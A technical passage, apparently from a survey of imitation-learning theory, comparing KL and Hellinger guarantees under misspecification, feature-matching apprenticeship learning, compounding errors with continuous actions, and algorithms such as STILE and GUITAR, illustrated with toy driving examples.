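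With linear rewards, the min-max risk has a factor of exactly 1 and an excess of order $1/n$, because the class also contains intermediate policies and its risk is curved.

### How much estimation costs under KL

The error term in the KL bound grows with $T$, and Xu and colleagues show that part of this growth is unavoidable for proper learners, which must return a member of the class. They construct a class with a separate policy for each step such that, for $G\le1$ and large enough $n$, every proper learner has an expected KL divergence of at least

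$$\frac{1}{64}\cdot\frac{T\,G^2\log|\Pi_0|}{n}$$

against some expert in the class. Their theorem states the bound with $|\Pi|$, the size of the whole class, in place of $|\Pi_0|$, but the proof establishes it for $|\Pi_0|$. Since $\log|\Pi|=T\log|\Pi_0|$ here, the stated version would grow as $T^2$ and contradict their own upper bound on long horizons.

An earlier version of the work, *Autoregressive Learning under Joint KL Analysis*, claimed an error of order $T^2$ for every proper learner. The 2026 version claims this rate only for classes in which the choice of policy at one step restricts the choices at other steps. Even for those classes, the proof requires $TG$ to be below about 4, so it does not establish quadratic growth over long horizons with a fixed $G$.

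Xu and colleagues argue that the linear growth persists under misspecification even if all steps share one policy. However, they bound the total divergence, which includes the floor under misspecification, so their argument doesn't show that the excess itself grows. The excess does grow when the expert repeats a random choice. Suppose the expert tosses a coin once to pick left or right and repeats that choice at $T$ obstacles, while the learner fits one parameter $\theta$ for the rewards $\theta a$ at every obstacle, with $\beta=1$. The expert's feature total has variance $T^2$ and the risk has curvature $\tfrac23T$, so the effective dimension is $1.5\,T$ and the expected excess is about $0.75\,T/n$. If the expert tossed a new coin at each obstacle, the variance would be only $T$ and the excess would stay at about $0.75/n$.

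### Reconciling the two results

Xu and colleagues conclude that the growing approximation factor is an artefact of Hellinger distance. They are right about the factor, but the dependence on the horizon has shifted to the term it multiplies, the smallest error achievable within the policy class.

The uniform policy is the best fit to the swerve expert under both measures. If the expert makes ten independent swerves, the KL floor is $10\times0.405\approx4.05$, while the squared Hellinger floor is

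$$2\Big(1-\big(\tfrac23\big)^{5}\Big)\approx1.74.$$

At 100 swerves, the KL floor is 40.5, while the squared Hellinger floor is within three billionths of its maximum of 2. A multiplier that does not depend on the horizon is easier to obtain when the quantity it multiplies grows with the horizon, as the KL floor does. For squared Hellinger distance, any multiplier above 1.15 makes the guarantee for ten swerves vacuous, because the bound then exceeds 2.

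The two measures differ more when the class excludes a rare action. If the expert takes that action once in a million trips, the KL floor is infinite, but the squared Hellinger floor can be as low as one millionth. Xu and colleagues rule this case out by assuming a finite $G$.

When all ratios are finite, the two results are closely linked. If no trajectory is more than $B$ times as probable under the expert as under a given policy, the KL divergence between them is at most $(2+\log B)$ times their squared Hellinger distance. With a ratio of at most $W$ per step, $\log B$ is at most $T\log W$. Since squared Hellinger distance never exceeds KL divergence, applying the KL bound and then converting its floor gives

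$$D_{\mathrm H}^2\big(\mathbb P^{\pi^{\mathrm E}},\mathbb P^{\hat\pi}\big)\lesssim(1+\varepsilon)(2+T\log W)\min_{\pi\in\Pi}D_{\mathrm H}^2\big(\mathbb P^{\pi^{\mathrm E}},\mathbb P^{\pi}\big)+\text{estimation error}.$$

This is essentially the factor that Rohatgi and colleagues found, without the $1/\delta$ but with an estimation error that grows with $T$.

The choice of measure still affects which policy one should want. At 100 obstacles in the fog example, the learner that picks B has correctly minimised KL divergence. A designer who wants most complete trips to look like the expert's would prefer A, but more data will not lead a learner that minimises logarithmic loss to choose it. KL divergence better predicts what training will produce, while Hellinger distance shows when the resulting distribution over whole trips is needlessly far from the expert's.

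### A floor between KL and the worst case

In an appendix to *Fast Rates*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give a guarantee for likelihood fitting that measures the learner's error in Hellinger distance and the floor in Rényi divergence. For order $\alpha>1$, this divergence is

$$D_\alpha(P,Q)=\frac{1}{\alpha-1}\log\sum_xP(x)^{\alpha}Q(x)^{1-\alpha}.$$

As $\alpha$ falls to 1 it becomes the KL divergence, and as $\alpha$ grows it approaches the logarithm of the largest ratio $P(x)/Q(x)$. Higher orders thus give more weight to outcomes that $Q$ makes far too rare. For a finite class, any member $\pi^*$ and exact minimisation, the guarantee is

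$$D_{\mathrm H}^2\big(\mathbb P^{\pi^{\mathrm E}},\mathbb P^{\hat\pi}\big)\le2\inf_{\eta>0}\Big\{D_{1+\eta}\big(\mathbb P^{\pi^{\mathrm E}},\mathbb P^{\pi^*}\big)+\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{\eta n}\Big\}+\frac{4\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. A small $\eta$ keeps the floor close to the KL divergence but increases the second term, since a finite sample can contain a few trips with very large losses. As $n$ grows, a smaller $\eta$ becomes affordable.

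Suppose the driver goes straight once in 1,000 trips and the best policy in the class does so once in a million, with left and right equally likely in both. The KL divergence is 0.006, but the divergence of order 2 is 0.69 and the logarithm of the largest ratio is 6.9. Foster and colleagues' earlier bound for the misspecified case uses the χ² divergence, which is about 1 here, so that bound gives almost no information. With 1,000 trips and 95% confidence, the best $\eta$ in the newer bound is about 0.23, and the infimum term, including its factor of 2, is 0.064.

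The bound needs no limit on the ratio at each step, but it does need a finite Rényi divergence for some $\eta>0$. It is therefore still vacuous if the class excludes something the expert does, or if a misfit persists over a long trip. For the swerve expert and the uniform policy, the Rényi divergence of every order is 0.405 per decision, so three independent decisions push the bound above 2.

### Fitting a reward or fitting a policy

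Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour note that, with $d$ features and a class that contains the expert, cloning with log-linear policies and fitting a linear reward in a deterministic environment both have rate $d/n$, up to logarithmic factors. The choice between them therefore depends mainly on which class has the lower error floor and whether the learner can solve the decision process.

Suppose a driver chooses between lanes $x$ and $y$, then between a smooth and a rough line through a bend. The smooth line in lane $y$ earns 2 and everything else earns 0, with $\beta=1$. A soft-optimal driver anticipates the bend and picks lane $y$ on 81% of trips. A reward class with one feature, "smooth line in lane $y$", contains this driver's reward. A log-linear policy with the same feature cannot favour a lane at the first decision, because the feature is zero there, so its KL divergence from the driver's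 policy is at least 0.203.

Adding a policy feature for the lane choice removes the floor and, at 100 trips, raises the expected excess by only about 0.005. Cloning therefore loses little on a short road. But a long road might need a separate policy feature for every lane choice, since each leads to different prospects. The reward class would still need only one feature, because the backward pass computes those prospects.

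The advantage is reversed for a short-sighted driver. This driver ignores the bend ahead, chooses a lane by coin toss, and then takes the smooth line on 88% of visits to lane $y$. The log-linear policy with one feature now fits exactly. The reward class does not, because it cannot separate a preference for the smooth line from the foresight that would lead the driver to lane $y$. Its best fit, with $\theta\approx0.86$, picks lane $y$ on 63% of trips and the smooth line on 70% of visits to that lane. This leaves a KL divergence of 0.078 that more data cannot reduce.

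## What a small excess risk says about performance

As the swerve example showed, a learner can reach an excess risk of zero with the uniform policy and still hit the obstacle on a third of all trips, which the expert never does. How much that matters depends on how someone scores the driving. Under a test reward $r^{\mathrm{test}}$, which the learner never sees, the performance gap is

$$\mathrm{Gap}(\hat\pi)=\langle r^{\mathrm{test}},\mu^{\mathrm E}\rangle-\langle r^{\mathrm{test}},\mu^{\hat\pi}\rangle,$$

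the expert's expected total minus the learner's. With the test reward $a$, the uniform policy has no gap, since it and the expert both average zero. With the test reward $|a|$, its gap is one third.

The performance gap can be bounded by showing that the learner's distribution over trajectories is close to the expert's, or by showing only that the two get similar total reward under the reward functions in the class. For the same policy, one bound can be small while the other is large.

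### Closeness of whole trajectories

Suppose the total test reward of a trip always lies between 0 and $R$. The gap is then at most $R$ times the largest difference between the probabilities that the two trajectory laws give to any one event. Writing $D_{\mathrm H}$ for the Hellinger distance between the two laws, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality turns this into

$$\mathrm{Gap}(\hat\pi)\le R\,D_{\mathrm H}\sqrt{1-D_{\mathrm H}^2/4}.$$

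This holds for every such reward, including rewards that depend on the whole history of the trip.

When the distance is small and the expert is deterministic, the earlier bound of $4R\,D_{\mathrm H}^2$ is much better. Foster and colleagues also cover experts who randomise. Up to constants and a logarithm, their bound is

$$\mathrm{Gap}(\hat\pi)\lesssim\sigma D_{\mathrm H}+R\,D_{\mathrm H}^2,\qquad \sigma^2=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb E^{\pi^{\mathrm E}}\big[(V_t(s_t)-Q_t(s_t,a_t))^2\big].$$

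Here $V_t$ and $Q_t$ are the expert's expected test reward from step $t$ onwards, before and after it chooses the action. So $\sigma^2$ measures how much the expert's random choices affect the score. It is zero for a deterministic expert and never exceeds $R^2$.

$\sigma$ can also be zero for an expert who randomises. Under $|a|$, both of the swerve expert's actions earn 1, so $\sigma=0$. A learner who goes straight with a small probability $p$, and otherwise swerves evenly, has a squared Hellinger distance of about $p$ and a gap of exactly $p$. If the test reward is instead 1 for going right and 0 otherwise, then $\sigma^2=\tfrac14$. A learner who goes right on 45% of trips and left on 55% then has a squared distance of 0.0025 and a gap of 0.05, its square root. If the class contains the expert, the squared distance falls like $1/n$, so the guaranteed gap falls like $1/n$ under $|a|$ and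 like $1/\sqrt n$ under the reward for going right. Foster and colleagues prove that no method can improve on this dependence on $\sigma$ in general, even if it can query the expert.

Under misspecification, the distance stops falling at the floor. For the uniform policy $D_{\mathrm H}^2=0.367$, and with $R=1$ the bound on the gap is 0.58. With ten independent obstacles, the squared distance is 1.74 and the bound is 0.99, which gives almost no information. The bound is this large because it must hold for every reward, and for some rewards the gap is nearly that large. If a trip scores 1 only when the driver avoids all ten obstacles, the expert always scores 1 and the uniform policy scores $(2/3)^{10}\approx0.02$ on average. If the score is instead the share of obstacles avoided, the gap is one third, the same as with one obstacle.

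For other rewards the bound is far too high. In the earlier example of a road with two obstacles, the coin-tosser has the same occupancy measure as the pooled log of two consistent drivers. The squared Hellinger distance between the pooled log and the coin-tosser is 0.59 and the bound is 0.71, but the performance gap is zero for every reward that depends only on the current state and action.

### Matching the expert on a class of rewards

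For a reward class $\mathcal R$, define the largest gap that any of its members reveals:

$$D_{\mathcal R}(\mu,\mu')=\sup_{r\in\mathcal R}\langle r,\mu-\mu'\rangle.$$

For linear rewards with $\|\theta\|\le B_\theta$, this is $B_\theta$ times the distance between the two vectors of expected feature totals. A learner can choose its policy by minimising

$$D_{\mathcal R}(\hat\mu^{\mathrm E},\mu^\pi)-\beta H(\pi)$$

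over all policies, where $\hat\mu^{\mathrm E}$ holds the visit frequencies in the demonstrations. This is the min-max problem of the earlier sections with the order of the two players reversed. If $\mathcal R$ is compact and convex and $\beta>0$, a minimax theorem lets the players swap without changing the resulting policy. The bound that follows therefore applies to the min-max learner already described.

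Let $\Delta_n(\mathcal R)$ be the largest difference, over rewards in the class, between the expert's average total in the sample and its true expected total. Let $\Delta_H$ be the largest difference in entropy between any two policies. If the test reward belongs to $\mathcal R$, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour bound the gap in four lines:

$$\begin{aligned}
\mathrm{Gap}(\hat\pi)&\le D_{\mathcal R}(\mu^{\mathrm E},\mu^{\hat\pi})\\
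&\le D_{\mathcal R}(\hat\mu^{\mathrm E},\mu^{\hat\pi})+\Delta_n(\mathcal R)\\
&\le D_{\mathcal R}(\hat\mu^{\mathrm E},\mu^{\mathrm E})+\beta\big(H(\hat\pi)-H(\pi^{\mathrm E})\big)+\Delta_n(\mathcal R)\\
&\le 2\Delta_n(\mathcal R)+\beta\Delta_H.
\end{aligned}$$

The first line holds because the test reward is one of the rewards in the supremum. The second line replaces the expert's true behaviour with the sample, which introduces an error of at most $\Delta_n$. The third line holds because $\hat\pi$ minimises the learner's objective over a set of policies that includes the expert's, so the expert's objective value cannot be lower than that of $\hat\pi$. The last line bounds what remains by the sampling error and the entropy range.

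A misspecification term would have entered in the third line. The usual argument compares the learner with the best member of a restricted class, and the distance from that member to the expert stays in the bound. Here the comparison is with the expert itself, because the learner searches all policies. No step uses a reward that makes the expert optimal, so the expert can be as bad or as erratic as it likes. If the expert acts on history, the Markov policy with the same occupancy measure takes its place in the comparison. (A learner that can carry out only some policies does pay an extra term, the smallest $D_{\mathcal R}$ between the expert and any policy it can execute.)

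For linear rewards, a Bernstein inequality makes the bound explicit. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\mathrm{Gap}(\hat\pi)\le\beta\Delta_H+2B_\theta\left(\sqrt{\frac{2\,\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)\log(2/\delta)}{n}}+\frac{4B_\phi\log(2/\delta)}{n}\right).$$

In the swerve example with $B_\theta=1$ and 95% confidence, the sampling part equals the earlier slow-rate bound, 0.84 after 100 trips and 0.057 after 10,000. At $\beta=1$ the entropy part adds $\log3\approx1.10$, which makes the bound useless because the largest possible gap is 1. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour note that letting $\beta$ shrink like $1/\sqrt n$ preserves the overall rate. With $\beta=0.01$ at 10,000 trips, the entropy part is 0.011.

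The entropy term lowers the learner's performance when the cap on $\theta$ binds. Suppose a driver goes right on 80% of trips and left on 20%, for an average action of 0.6. With $\beta=2$ and a cap of 1, the learner ends at the cap and its average action is 0.32. Under the test reward $a$, its average reward therefore stays 0.28 below the driver's, however long the log is. If the cap doesn't bind, the learner's feature totals equal the sample averages, and the entropy term causes no loss under the rewards in the class.

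The gap shrinks at the slow rate, $1/\sqrt n$, because it scales with the sampling error, while the excess risk scales with the square of that error. If 55 of 100 swerves go right, the learner's excess risk is about 0.0075, but its gap under the test reward $-a$ is 0.1.

*Of Moments and Matching* (2021) compares this kind of reward matching, which needs access to the environment, with offline methods that match value functions ($Q$) using only the expert's data. The offline methods' errors can grow with the square of the horizon. Reward matching is a harder problem but gives a stronger guarantee.

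### Several policies can match equally well

For the swerve expert and the rewards $\theta a$ with $|\theta|\le1$, $D_{\mathcal R}$ is the size of the learner's average action. With unlimited data and $\beta=0$, every policy that goes left as often as right is a solution.

| Policy (left, straight, right) | Largest gap under θa | Gap under \|a\| | Squared Hellinger distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1/2, 0, 1/2) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
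| (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | 0 | 1/3 | 0.367 |
| (0, 1, 0) | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| (1, 0, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0.586 |

Copying the expert, acting uniformly and always going straight are equally valid solutions, although always going straight hits the obstacle every time. Always going left avoids every collision, yet no policy is farther from the expert as measured by the class. With any $\beta>0$, the entropy bonus selects the uniform policy among the tied solutions. This limits collisions here only because going straight is just one of three actions. If four of six actions led into the obstacle and the feature were zero for all four, the uniform policy would crash on two thirds of trips.

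The theorem holds in all these cases, since it guarantees a small gap only under rewards in the class. With $|a|$ as a second feature, a policy must have an average action of 0 and an average $|a|$ of 1 to match the expert, and only the expert's policy has both.

### Apprenticeship learning

The idea of matching feature totals is much older than these bounds. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assumed that the expert was trying, perhaps without success, to maximise a reward $w^*\!\cdot\phi(s)$ with known features and unknown weights. Their setting has no entropy bonus and discounts later rewards by a factor $\gamma$. The algorithm starts from any policy and repeats two steps:

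1. Find the weights, of length at most 1, under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the largest margin.
2. Compute the best policy for those weights and add it to the collection.

The algorithm stops when the margin drops below a tolerance $\varepsilon$. The learner then draws one of the collected policies at random before each trip, with probabilities chosen to bring the average feature totals as close as possible to the expert's. Since the true weights have length at most 1, the learner's total reward differs from the expert's by at most about $\varepsilon$. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a textbook, still gives this as the reason for matching features instead of trying to recover the true reward.

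In the swerve example, the result depends on the starting policy. If the algorithm starts with "always left", the expert beats that policy by the most at $w=1$. The best policy for $w=1$ is "always right", and an even mixture of the two matches the expert's average. That mixture happens to be the expert's policy. If the algorithm starts with "always straight", the margin is already zero, so it stops immediately and returns a policy that always crashes.

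Abbeel and Ng prove that

$$m\ge\frac{2k}{(\varepsilon(1-\gamma))^2}\log\frac{2k}{\delta}$$

demonstrations are enough for $k$ features. For ten features, 95% confidence and an average error of 0.1 per step, this comes to about 12,000. The number of states does not appear, and neither does the quality of the expert.

The algorithm needed far less data in their driving simulator. One of the researchers drove for two minutes in each of five styles, and the algorithm matched 15 features describing lanes and the distance to the nearest car. In the "nasty" style, which aimed to hit as many cars as possible, the demonstrator was colliding with another car 11.7% of the time and the learned policy 13.3%. In the "nice" style, the figures were 0% and 0.01%. The researchers chose each final policy by inspecting the candidates, so the trials illustrate the method more than they test the guarantee.

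The limit on the length of the weight vector depends on the units of the features. *Apprenticeship Learning using Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Gradient Methods* (2012) objects that the guarantee holds only if the designer's scaling of the features agrees with the true one. Suppose a driver loses one unit of reward per metre from the lane's centre. If the designer records that distance in kilometres, the true weight is 1,000, and a mismatch of only 0.001 in the feature loses one unit of reward. This dependence on units enters the bound above through the factor $B_\theta$.

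### Beating the expert when the signs are known

A learner who matches a bad driver's totals can be neither much worse nor much better than that driver. Three years after Abbeel and Ng, Syed and Schapire removed the limit on how much better the learner can be in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*. They assumed that the designer knows which features are good or bad. After the signs of the bad features are flipped, all true weights are non-negative and can be scaled to sum to 1. *Apprenticeship Learning via Frank-Wolfe* (2019) treats the two approaches as one problem with different sets of weights, a ball for Abbeel and Ng and this smaller set for Syed and Schapire.

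The learner now plays a game against an opponent who picks the weights. With $\phi(\pi)$ for a policy's expected feature totals, the value of the game is

$$v^*=\max_{\pi}\min_{w}\;w\cdot\big(\phi(\pi)-\phi^{\mathrm E}\big).$$

The game's value $v^*$ is never negative. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, the value is the same if the opponent chooses the weights first, and for any fixed weights the best policy earns at least as much as the expert. If some policy beats the expert on every feature, $v^*$ is positive. Syed and Schapire's algorithm raises the weight of features on which the current policy does poorly, computes the best policy for the new weights, and repeats. The resulting mixture of policies earns at least the expert's total plus $v^*-\varepsilon$. The number of rounds grows with $\log k$, compared with $k\log k$ for the earlier method.

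The driver who goes left, straight and right with probabilities 0.45, 0.10 and 0.45 averages 0 on $a$ and 0.9 on $|a|$. If the designer declares that larger values of both features are good, then $v^*=0.1$, because any policy that never goes straight and goes right on at least 55% of trips improves both by at least 0.1. But if the designer is wrong about $a$ and the true reward is $-a$, a learner who always goes right scores 1 lower than the driver. A designer who is unsure of a feature's sign can include both the feature and its negative. If every feature has its negative in the list, $v^*$ is zero and the learner can only match the expert.

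Syed and Schapire compared the methods on a simulated three-lane highway, with features for speed, collisions and leaving the road.

| Demonstrator | Demonstrator's driving | Feature matching | Known signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast, indifferent to collisions | fast, 1.1 collisions per second | fast, 1.1 | fast, 0.5 |
| Slow, tries to crash and leave the road | slow, 2.23 collisions, 8.0 off-roads | slow, 2.23 and 8.0 | medium speed, 0 and 0 |
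| None | | | medium speed, 0 and 0 |

The learner improved on the fast demonstrator by more than the theorem guarantees. That driver was already at top speed, so no policy could beat it on every feature and $v^*$ was zero. The learner with no demonstrations got the same results as the one trained on the slow demonstrator. Knowing the signs of the feature weights was therefore enough for safe driving in this simulator, and the demonstrations only set a standard that the learner had to reach.

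### Continuous actions and compounding errors

When actions are continuous, a learner may be unable to bring its distribution over whole trajectories close to the expert's, even if the policy class contains the expert. Suppose a driver's steering angle is a smooth function of the car's position. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, show that a learner can estimate such a function from $n$ samples to within an error of order $1/n$ and still have zero probability of choosing exactly the right angle. The squared Hellinger distance between the learner and a deterministic expert is then 2, its maximum, so the bound based on it gives no information.

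Small errors in angle might still cause only small losses. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that they need not, even in systems that look benign. In their construction the expert is smooth and deterministic, and disturbances die out exponentially fast, both when nobody steers and when the expert does. A learner can reduce its error on the expert's own states to some small $\epsilon_n$. But consider any learner that returns a "simple" policy, meaning a smooth one that depends only on the current state and whose noise does not vary with the state. For some system in the family, its performance gap is at least a constant times

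$$\min\{1.05^{T}\epsilon_n,\;c\},$$

where $c$ depends only on how smooth the policy is. The factor $1.05^T$ is about 130 for 100 steps and 17,000 for 200.

The proof uses two systems that produce identical demonstrations. In one numerical version, an error in one coordinate is multiplied at each step by $1.2+b$ in the first system and by $-0.95+b$ in the second, where $b$ is the learner's correction. The expert knows which system it is in and cancels the error completely, with $b=-1.2$ or $b=0.95$. The demonstrations contain no such errors, so the learner cannot tell from them which correction is right. The two multipliers always differ by 2.15, so no single $b$ can bring both between $-1$ and $1$. The best compromise, $b=-0.125$, makes the error 1.075 times larger at every step, which turns one millimetre into 1.4 metres after 100 steps. Either system would have been stable with no control,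 because in the first system a second coordinate damps the error. Copying the expert on the demonstrated states removes that damping.

The result applies to cloning, and also to inverse reinforcement learning and offline reinforcement learning if they use only the recorded data. It does not apply to a learner that knows the dynamics, because that learner can tell which system it is in and consider only policies that keep that system stable. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour point out that the matching bound has no exponential factor for this reason. Their learner computes each policy's total reward over a full trajectory in the actual environment. If errors accumulate and affect the features, the policy's totals no longer match the expert's. The bound still requires that the test reward lie in the class and that $\Delta_n$ be small.

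Some remedies work without a model of the dynamics. On the constructed system, errors grew under ordinary cloning. Diffusion policies, which can represent complicated distributions over actions, did better. Executing several predicted actions in a row before looking at the state again (action chunking) helped further, but random steering still beat every learned policy. Simchowitz and colleagues also prove that ordinary cloning avoids the exponential growth if the expert's states are spread widely enough. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) obtains this spread by adding noise to the expert's actions during recording, without querying the expert again. If the dynamics are unstable and the state has enough dimensions, demonstrations alone are not enough for any policy class, and the factor becomes $2^T$.

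These are worst cases. The walking robots trained by behaviour cloning in Foster and colleagues' experiments also had continuous actions, but their performance gap did not grow with the horizon.

### Test rewards outside the class

The matching bound assumes that the test reward is in the class, which no amount of data can confirm because demonstrations do not record that reward. According to *Modeling Human Driving Behavior through Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2020), the guarantee that the learner does no worse than the expert is lost if the true cost function is outside the class. In the swerve example, if the designer lists only $a$, the car scores perfectly on the class but crashes.

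The guarantee weakens only gradually, though. Suppose the test reward differs from some member of the class by at most $\varepsilon$ at every step. This can add at most $\varepsilon$ per step to the expert's total and take at most $\varepsilon$ per step from the learner's, so the gap grows by at most $2T\varepsilon$. Abbeel and Ng describe the same effect as graceful degradation. For $|a|$ and the class $\theta a$, the best approximation is the constant $\tfrac12$, a trivial reward that does not affect the gap. It is off by $\tfrac12$ for every action, so the bound allows the gap to grow by $2\times\tfrac12=1$. Always going straight has a gap of exactly 1, so the bound cannot be improved here.

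The reward class has to contain the reward by which someone will judge the learner, whatever the expert's motives were. Abbeel and Ng argued for the approach on the grounds that people can usually list what matters in driving even if they cannot say how much each item counts. That is plausible for speed, lanes and collisions, but it fails for anything the designer forgot to list, and no one can detect such an omission from the matched totals.

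A designer can widen the class until it contains every bounded reward, at a price in data. *Minimax Optimal Online Imitation Learning via Replay Estimation* (2022) does this for finite problems, with no entropy bonus, and bounds the expected gap by a constant times

$$T\sqrt{|\mathcal S|/n},$$

where $|\mathcal S|$ is the number of states and each step's reward lies between 0 and 1. With 100 states and 10,000 demonstrations this is a tenth of the maximum total, up to the constant. With a million states the bound exceeds the maximum and says nothing. A short list of features avoids this cost by leaving most rewards unprotected.

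A designer can test the learned policy on quantities that the learner did not match. For the swerve expert, no trips in the log hit the obstacle, but a third do when the uniform policy is simulated, so a few dozen simulated trips would expose the missing feature. The check works only for quantities that someone thinks to measure, but they can be measured before the car goes on the road, whereas the test reward cannot.

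## Using the environment when the learner cannot copy the expert

The matching bound compares the learner with the expert because the learner may choose any policy. Many real learners have sensors or bodies that limit which policies they can follow. Such a learner will inevitably make some mistakes, and it cannot tell from the demonstrations which ones are serious.

In the earlier example, the driver always goes left but the learner's steering no longer turns left. Going straight and going right are equally far from the log, each with an infinite KL divergence and a squared Hellinger distance of 2. The learner has to try them, at least in a simulator, to find out that only one ends in a collision.

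### A tournament between policies

Espinosa-Dice and colleagues begin with a learner that has unlimited computing power and knows the dynamics. Their algorithm for this case, STILE (Scheffé Tournament Imitation Learning), searches a finite policy class $\Pi$. They discount later rewards by a factor $\gamma$, so $1/(1-\gamma)$ serves as the horizon. Let $d^\pi$ be the discounted occupancy measure of a policy $\pi$, scaled to sum to 1.

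For every pair of policies, the learner builds a test function that equals 1 wherever the first policy spends more time than the second, and $-1$ everywhere else. No other function with values between $-1$ and 1 separates the two better. The learner collects these functions in a set $\mathcal F$ and returns

$$\hat\pi\in\arg\min_{\pi\in\Pi}\,\max_{f\in\mathcal F}\Big(\mathbb E_{d^\pi}[f]-\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}f(s_i,a_i)\Big),$$

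where the $N$ state-action pairs are independent draws from the expert. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\mathrm{Gap}(\hat\pi)\le\frac{3}{1-\gamma}\min_{\pi\in\Pi}\|d^\pi-d^{\mathrm E}\|_1+\tilde O\Big(\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{N}}\Big).$$

The factor 3 comes from the triangle inequality. Let $D$ be the distance from the expert to the closest policy in the class. Apart from sampling error, that policy scores at most $D$ on every test, and the winner's worst score is no higher. The test for these two policies therefore implies that the winner is within $2D$ of the closest policy. Since the closest policy is $D$ away from the expert, the winner is within $3D$ of the expert.

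Suppose the class for the swerve expert contains three policies: uniform, always left and always straight. With unlimited data their worst scores are 2/3, 1 and 2, so the learner picks the uniform policy, even though "always left" never hits the obstacle. Under any reward between 0 and 1, the uniform policy falls short of the expert by at most 1/3, whereas "always left" falls short by 1/2 if the reward is for going right. The guarantee is vacuous here, since it bounds the gap by $3\times2/3=2$ and no gap can exceed 1.

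The tournament also compares every pair of policies. A thousand policies make 499,500 pairs, and a network with only 100 binary weights gives about $10^{30}$ policies. STILE shows that a modest number of demonstrations can be enough, but it is infeasible to run on a neural network.

### A lower bound on queries

A learner that does not know the dynamics has to explore. In *When is Agnostic Reinforcement Learning Statistically Tractable?*, Jia, Li and colleagues (2023) sketch a proof that this can take exponentially long even if the learner can ask for the expert's value $Q(s,a)$ of any action in any state. For any horizon $T$ and any $C$ up to $2^T$, they construct a class of $C$ policies and a family of environments with two actions. Every learner that comes within 1/4 of the best possible total reward needs on the order of $C$ queries to either a simulator or the expert.

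The environment is a binary tree in which $T-2$ choices lead to one of $2^{T-2}$ states. At one secret state, one of the two actions earns 1. Every other state leads to a random exit state, and each exit state has its own correct action, which also earns 1. The expert knows the correct action at every exit state, so its value is 1 on both branches of every choice and can't be used to locate the secret state. Each policy in the learner's class follows a fixed sequence of actions. One of these sequences earns 1, but to find it the learner has to check the states one by one. Learning the correct actions at the exit states instead takes on the order of $2^T$ queries. With 30 steps, the largest class in the construction has about 500 million policies.

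The best policy in this class does as well as the expert, so the theorem also rules out an efficient guarantee of competing with the best policy the learner can execute. The theorem is consistent with the bound for STILE, because a learner given the dynamics is also given the location of the secret place.

If the class contains the expert, the difficulty disappears. Jia and colleagues cite an older algorithm, AggreVaTe, that then needs on the order of

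$$\frac{A^2T^2}{\varepsilon^2}\log\frac{|\Pi|}{\delta}$$

trajectories and expert queries to come within $\varepsilon$, where $A$ is the number of actions. For 60 steps, two actions, $\varepsilon=1/4$ and a class of $2^{59}$ policies, this is about ten million up to a constant, compared with $6\times10^{17}$ without the expert in the class. *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which restates the theorem, describes the assumption that the class contains the expert as a strong one in practice.

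### Policy completeness

Espinosa-Dice and colleagues replace that assumption with a weaker one. The advantage $A^\pi_r(s,a)$ is the extra reward, under $r$, from taking action $a$ once in state $s$ and then following $\pi$, compared with following $\pi$ throughout. Let $\rho$ be the distribution of the expert's states. The reward-agnostic policy completeness error is

$$\epsilon_\Pi=\max_{\pi\in\Pi,\,r\in\mathcal R}\Big\{\mathbb E_{s\sim\rho}\Big[\max_a A^\pi_r(s,a)\Big]-\max_{\pi'\in\Pi}\mathbb E_{s\sim\rho}\,\mathbb E_{a\sim\pi'(\cdot\mid s)}\big[A^\pi_r(s,a)\big]\Big\}.$$

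The first term is the largest one-step improvement any action could bring, and the second is the largest that a policy in the class can achieve. Their difference, in the worst case over current policies and rewards, is the improvement the learner misses at the expert's states because its policy class is limited.

Suppose the reward class for the car that cannot turn left contains only $|a|$. Going right then gets the same reward as the left swerve the car cannot make, so $\epsilon_\Pi=0$ even though the policy class lacks the expert. If the reward class also contains $(1-a)/2$, which is 1 for left, 1/2 for straight and 0 for right, $\epsilon_\Pi$ is at least 1/2.

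### The GUITAR algorithm

GUITAR (Guiding Imitators with Arbitrary Resets) looks for a policy in $\Pi$ that matches the expert under every reward in $\mathcal R$. It starts from any policy and repeats two steps for $K$ rounds:

1. Move the reward towards the one under which the expert most outperforms the latest policy, with a penalty for straying far from the previous reward.
2. Compute a policy for the new reward, working backwards from the last time step. At step $t$, place the learner in states recorded at step $t$, and choose the member of $\Pi$ with the highest average advantage, given the choices already made for later steps.

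The second step is an older method called policy search by dynamic programming. Restarting from recorded states makes the search much shorter. If a road has 30 two-way forks and only one sequence of turns earns a reward, a learner that always starts at the beginning may have to try a billion sequences. If it starts at the expert's last fork, then the one before, and so on, it needs at most 60 trials.

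With unlimited expert data, and rewards between 0 and 1 at each step, the average of the $K$ policies satisfies

$$\mathrm{Gap}(\bar\pi)\le T\epsilon_\Pi+T^2\epsilon+T\sqrt{\frac{\log|\mathcal R|}{K}}.$$

The first two terms come from writing the expert's lead under the current reward as a sum, over the expert's states, of the learner's advantages for the expert's actions. Each advantage is at most that of the best action in the same state. After the backward search, a policy in the class could still gain an average advantage of at most $T\epsilon$ per step, and $\epsilon_\Pi$ accounts for the remaining advantage, which is out of reach for the class.

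The term $T\epsilon_\Pi$ is the error due to misspecification, and more practice does not reduce it. The second term measures how imprecisely the learner carries out the backward search. Setting $\epsilon=1/T$ reduces this term to $T$, but no gap can exceed $T$ anyway, so a useful guarantee needs a smaller $\epsilon$. The last term is the regret of the reward updates. With 1,000 candidate rewards, about 69,000 rounds reduce it to 0.01 per step.

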